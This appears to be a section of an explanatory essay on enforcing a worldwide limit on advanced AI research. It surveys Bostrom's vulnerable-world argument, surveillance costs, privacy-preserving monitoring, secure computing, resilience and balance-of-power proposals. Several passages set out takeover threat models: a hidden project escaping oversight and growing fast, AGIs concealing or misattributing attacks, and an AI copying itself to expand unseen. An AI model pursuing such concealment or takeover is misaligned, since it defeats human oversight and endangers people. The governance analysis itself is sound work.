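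Rivals might attack the enforcer before seeing how it behaved. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports the philosopher's argument that China would have a strong incentive to attack first if the United States approached a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear deterrent. Ord was criticising plans to win a race to superintelligence, but an American monopoly on advanced AI would look much the same to China, even if the United States said it would use the AI only for inspections.

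Plan A reduces this problem by making the enforcers watch each other. The United States and China would raise the limit on AI capability together, let each other audit the data centres that held their systems, and have AI from other companies and countries monitor what those systems did. Other countries would get access to the AI and a share of the benefits, but little real say in the rules. Around 2040, once people were very certain that AI was aligned, it would get final control over things like nuclear weapons, so that no government could use them to overturn the settlement. This would replace human enforcement with something more durable, but only if people were right about alignment.

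An enforcer would also have to decide whether to keep improving its AI. If it stopped, violators could gradually catch up, eroding its advantage in finding them. If it continued, it would be doing the recursive self-improvement that the limit was meant to prevent. Specialised tools for analysing images and shipping records would avoid much of this problem, and the MIRI draft would permit them. They would help most with large sites and new chips, and least with a small cluster whose owner bought the hardware years earlier.

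## What near-complete control would cost, and the alternatives

A regime that had to find almost every small cluster would need to watch people as well as data centres. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that humanity might need surveillance on this scale.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

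- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

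Bostrom classifies dangerous technologies partly by who could do the damage. With "easy nukes", such as the bomb made from metal and glass, any individual could destroy a city. With a "safe first strike", a few powerful states each have a strong incentive to attack. He suggests that a race to build superintelligence could resemble the second case, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to someone more reckless. Recursive self-improvement fits the second case as long as it needs a large laboratory, but it would be closer to easy nukes if it became possible on a few chips.

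Deterrence would do little to reduce the risk from easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause destruction would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster would take one person or a million. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number lowers the chance of disaster by about 5 percentage points. A law that deterred half of all potential AI violators would have the same weakness if one violator were enough to cause a disaster.

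Bostrom therefore sees only two general remedies, which are extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them.

### Whether a limit requires a singleton

Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, an AI or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement.

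A comprehensive limit on AI research would need much less authority than that. Even the governance Bostrom has in mind would only have to settle disputes that would lead to devastation if left unresolved, and states could still disagree about everything else. He adds that, in theory, one superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency.

The authority needed to enforce the limit depends largely on how much hardware dangerous research requires. If it takes thousands of chips, an agreement among the United States, China and the countries that supply chipmakers might be enough. Other governments would lose access to some hardware but keep control of their own police.

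If 16 chips are enough, every government would have to police its own population, and the coalition would have to make sure it did. Bostrom compares a state that refused, even if it did so because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Other countries would feel entitled to force it to comply. The result would be a world authority over a single subject, but it would need enough power to overrule any state, and it might use that power for more than AI.

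A permanent limit also needs more authority than a temporary one, such as a ten-year agreement that the major powers could let expire, because it would have to bind every future government that wanted to leave.

### The cost of watching people

Bostrom describes an extreme form of surveillance, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI analyses the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Encrypting a computer would not hide illegal research, because the cameras could see the screen.

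Bostrom estimates that if this cost $140 per person a year, covering everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. The table also applies his $140 figure to narrower groups, with the illustrative assumption that the system wrongly accuses one person in a thousand each year.

| People under surveillance | Number | Yearly cost | People wrongly accused each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with the relevant skills | 20,000 | $2.8 million | 20 |
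| Software engineers and chip company staff | 30 million | $4.2 billion | 30,000 |
| Everyone | 8.3 billion | $1.2 trillion | 8.3 million |

Money would not be the main obstacle for the first two groups, since the total would be less than $3 billion even if the authorities spent a thousand times as much on each researcher. The number of innocent suspects is harder to accept. If the second group included ten real violators, the system would accuse 3,000 innocent people for each of them. Bostrom thinks the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but only after bombs had destroyed several cities.

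He concedes that surveillance could also protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. People who thought everything they said was recorded might become guarded and conventional. A world government could be remote from the people it ruled, and if a harmful ideology captured it, there would be no rival governments to oppose it.

A surveillance system built with good intentions can also come under the control of other people. Bostrom quotes a 2013 warning by the writer Julian Sanchez that such systems are hard to dismantle once built, and that people acting from panic or malice could later use them. He replies that a reliable system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Governments could therefore build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused. He also thinks a careful project in calm times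 might prevent a worse one in a crisis. This is possible, but it depends on later governments choosing not to use the powerful system they inherit.

### Lost benefits and uncorrected mistakes

A limit would also delay whatever good more capable AI might do. Bostrom points out that delay is a serious loss for anyone who cares a lot about people now alive, because many of them are dying of causes that better technology might prevent. About 62 million people die each year. If unrestricted AI research would eventually let medicine prevent 1% of these deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 620,000 more deaths. But the delay would save more lives than that, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0075 percentage points.

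Even if medicine could prevent every death, a year's delay would be worthwhile, counting only the lives of people alive today, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's example, the fourth year of a pause reduced the risk of catastrophe by 0.8 points, which would be just enough if the catastrophe killed everyone. The comparison leaves out poverty, future generations and the risk of leaks during the delay. Exemptions for medical and other narrow AI would reduce the losses from delay.

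Mistakes in the rules could last a long time. If a regime banned harmless research, the experiments that could show it was harmless would be illegal. Bostrom has a similar worry that a world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative that worked better.

Using AI to enforce the limit could make this worse. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI will make it technically feasible to build very durable institutions with almost any goals, because software can preserve a detailed statement of those goals without losing information. Such an institution could keep enforcing a bad rule long after its founders would have dropped it. Members could set the limit to expire unless they renewed it every few years, but then any government whose consent was needed for renewal could end the limit by doing nothing.

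### Monitoring that reveals less

Surveillance can work without showing the watchers everything. For example, a dog trained to smell explosives reveals only whether a bag contains a bomb. In his 2018 talk *The future of surveillance*, Ben Garfinkel explores how new methods might similarly increase the benefits of surveillance without increasing its drawbacks.

One such method lets two organisations compare encrypted lists and learn only which entries appear on both. An agency could use it to compare its list of chip buyers with a power company's list of customers whose electricity use never falls at night. Technology companies already use this method to warn people about leaked passwords. The method would work less well against a violator who bought chips under a false name.

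Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must approve any use of the system and each sees only the information it needs. Suppose seven governments each hold part of a key and any five can unlock a site's data. If each government independently approved 20% of abusive searches and 80% of justified ones, only 0.5% of abusive searches would go ahead, compared with 85% of justified ones. But governments have allies, and any three could block a search, so three allies could protect a hidden site belonging to one of them.

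In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper from the technology nonprofit Foresight Institute, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann compare three kinds of monitoring. They expect ordinary surveillance from above to lead to abuse. Letting the public watch the authorities in return might limit abuse, but nobody would have any privacy. They prefer an automatic network that shows data to people only when it detects a warning sign everyone agreed on beforehand, though they think it would be difficult to build.

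The US National Security Agency once developed something similar called ThinThread, which encrypted information about individuals until a judge found good reason to suspect them of a serious crime. The agency cancelled the programme just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections. This suggests that a government may abandon privacy safeguards even when it has the technology to keep them.

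In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd credits the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with the idea of using encryption to protect privacy under worldwide AGI surveillance. Omohundro's related work is still at an early stage. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want developers to build AI systems with mathematical proofs that they meet human requirements. Advanced AI would help find the proofs, and a much simpler program could check them. A chip could then block any program without a valid proof.

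Omohundro applies this to law in *Regulating AGI*. He expects AGI to defeat liability rules because it could hide its origin, and he wants mathematically provable contracts to replace them. Tegmark and Omohundro thought such methods would soon be feasible, but their paper ends with a list of unsolved problems.

Mathematicians can prove that a program never touches a certain part of a computer's memory, but a limit on AI research would require proving that a program does no AI research, which has no agreed formal definition. A proof about a chip's design also cannot rule out a back door added at the factory, and none of this affects chips that people already own. The Oxford scheme for checking encrypted records in a neutral data centre is closer to practical use, but it covers only declared sites.

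### Fast growth against strong defence

The alternatives to near-complete control accept that some project may escape, so each of them has to cope with one that escapes and grows fast. Take again the hidden project that starts with a thousandth of the defenders' resources, while the defenders double theirs every two years. If the project doubles its resources v times a year and needs R times as much as the defenders to win, it will be strong enough after

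log₂(1,000 × R) / (v − 0.5) years

The table shows the result when attack is easy (the project needs only a tenth of the defenders' resources), when the two sides are evenly matched, and when defence is strong (the project needs ten times the defenders' resources).

| The project doubles its resources every | Attack is easy | Evenly matched | Defence is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 13 years | 20 years | 27 years |
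| Six months | 4.4 years | 6.6 years | 8.9 years |
| Month | 7 months | 10 months | 14 months |

Better defence delays a lone project much longer when the project grows slowly. Changing from easy attack to strong defence adds about 13 years if the project doubles its resources every year, but only seven months if it doubles them every month. People who expect monthly doubling therefore have the most reason to accept near-complete control. Those who favour an alternative usually expect slower growth, or think a lone project would never be strong enough to win.

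### Secure computers and many centres of power

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann want to reduce the danger without giving anyone central control. They see civilisation as already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines with different goals, and fairly safe because nobody dominates it. If people knew how to constrain a single powerful AGI, they could instead deploy many AGIs, with different owners and purposes, to keep each other in check. Their model is the US Constitution, whose framers cared more about preventing tyranny than about designing an ideal government.

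This plan needs computers that an AGI cannot break into. The paper's best example is seL4, a small operating-system core that has a mathematical proof of its security and withstood a full-scale test attack. If the proof and its assumptions about the hardware are correct, greater intelligence does not improve an attacker's chances, which is true of few other defences.

Peterson and colleagues think the main obstacle is getting people to use secure systems. Engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but replacing the world's software would be enormously expensive, and companies rarely accept security that slows a system by more than 3%. They suggest replacing software gradually, as building codes do when they require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes during renovations. They consider the American electricity grid the most urgent case.

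Secure computers would slow an escaped project's growth by making it harder to steal money, chips and AI models, but they would not stop a project that already had its own chips and factories. Against physical attacks with advanced nanotechnology, Peterson and colleagues propose an "active shield", a network of machines that watch each other and immediately disable any that break the rules. They say the shield would have "an effective monopoly of force", so it would come close to being a singleton, though without a single ruler. They also admit that whoever could deploy one first might attack and that others might strike earlier out of fear, and they see no simple answer to this.

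They agree with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff is more likely than a slow one, so their defences would have to be in place before it began. They also expect human labour to lose most of its value, and would give everyone alive an equal share of the unclaimed resources in space so that people still had something to trade.

### Resilience in place of non-proliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against a sudden takeoff, comparing AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. New methods can appear quickly, but people and organisations need much longer to turn them into products, adopt them and reorganise their work. On this view, a project that made a breakthrough in secret would still be far from ruling the world.

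Narayanan and Kapoor oppose non-proliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They argue that enforcement would need ever more intrusive measures because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. They also think non-proliferation would make society more fragile, because a few companies would have great power and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everything built on it. They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, email filters can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

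The economist Robin Hanson also doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to Bostrom, he warns against relying too much on governance. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), by contrast, Nielsen thinks people may dismiss the danger too easily because they find a rogue AI implausible. He worries more about the power superintelligence would give its users and how much easier it would become to create dangerous technologies. If he is right, a resilient society would need defences against weapons that nobody has invented yet.

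METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic concerns research, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about adoption, so the evidence does not refute them. But a hidden project could skip some of the usual delays, since it would have no customers to persuade and could ignore regulators. It would still have to build machines and test them in the physical world. Resilience could make a real difference if that took years, but vaccines and repairs would probably come too late if it took only months.

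A commenter on Herd's essay thought biotechnology came closest to the extreme advantage for attackers that Herd describes. Bostrom makes the case for surveillance, but he also recommends protective measures in this field, such as better air filtration and monitoring of disease outbreaks. More generally, he wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangers they address. Resilience could therefore support a limit on AI by giving inspectors more time. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies mainly to a limit that concentrates AI in a few hands.

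### A balance among AI powers

Those who hold powerful AI might also restrain each other. A few governments might do this by threatening sabotage, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose. One of Herd's readers expected every major power to have superhuman advisers, which would presumably warn it if treating the situation as a fight to the finish would end in disaster.

Another reader asked Herd about a world with a hundred AGIs, none with more than about a fifth of the total power. In this scenario, each would know the others' strength so well that the weaker side would give way without a war. Herd doubted that this could last more than a few years. Some AGI holders might hide or make an attack look like someone else's, and the victim could not retaliate without knowing whom to blame. A third participant thought the AGIs would merge, because war wastes resources that they could share by bargaining.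 Herd replied that the winner of a war might get almost everything and would then have no reason to share.

In an online discussion of legal rights for AI, one participant proposed a "Madisonian" system, named after James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution. AI systems would own property, make contracts and pay for their own computing, so they could prosper by doing useful work. An AI considering rebellion would have to trust other rebels that had already shown themselves to be ruthless, and it would need robots to maintain its servers and power supply. Peaceful cooperation might then seem safer.

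The main objection was that such systems work for people because each person is weak alone. Someone who wants power has to recruit others, and rivals can notice and organise against them. An AI could copy itself and operate any number of machines without recruiting anyone. The other AIs would therefore have to notice every attempt to expand, even underground or elsewhere in the solar system, and stop each one in time.

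The proposer answered that other AIs would be the best guards, since they would not want a master either, and that copies might turn against each other as their experiences diverged. The proposer added that no plan can defeat an opponent defined as always finding the perfect counterattack, so it makes more sense to prevent such an opponent from arising.

This is a fair complaint about some arguments, but the objection assumes only that an AI could hide and grow. A balance of power needs almost as much monitoring as a ban does to guard against a fast leak. Its advantage is that the guards would have powerful AI of their own and a strong interest in using it, but every guard would also be a potential violator.

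### Whether a singleton could last

Much of the case for near-complete control rests on the fear that the first project to escape could rule the world permanently. In the Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons*, Wolf Tivy argues that such a ruler, or singleton, is neither likely nor stable. He thinks minds and governments stay united only while they face outside resistance. A world ruler would have no outside enemy, so its armies, agencies and industries would start competing with each other. Even an AI would have to divide its work among parts with different interests.

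Tivy also argues that a singleton would change the world so much that its original goals would no longer fit that world, as he thinks has happened to the American idea of liberty. As further support, he cites researchers at MIRI who tried for years to design an agent that could prove it would keep its own goals, but kept running into limits, proved by Gödel and others, on what a formal system can prove about itself.

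These theorems rule out certain kinds of proof, but an organisation can last for centuries without anyone proving that it will. Forethought reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Tivy about durability, partly because an AI's goals can be copied exactly, whereas human rulers die and their successors want different things. But copying goals exactly would not settle how to apply them in a changed world, so Tivy's argument keeps some force. Neither side has experience of AI institutions to draw on.

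Even if Tivy is right about singletons, a violator could do irreversible harm without ruling for long. An AI could destroy its rivals and kill people before breaking into warring factions. Tivy accepts this and expects AGI, if it works, to cause human extinction. He thinks it may be prudent to slow the growth of computing power so that the world has time to adapt, but he opposes making this caution a permanent system of human control. His argument about factions also applies to enforcers, since a coalition that had removed every visible threat would have less reason to stay together.
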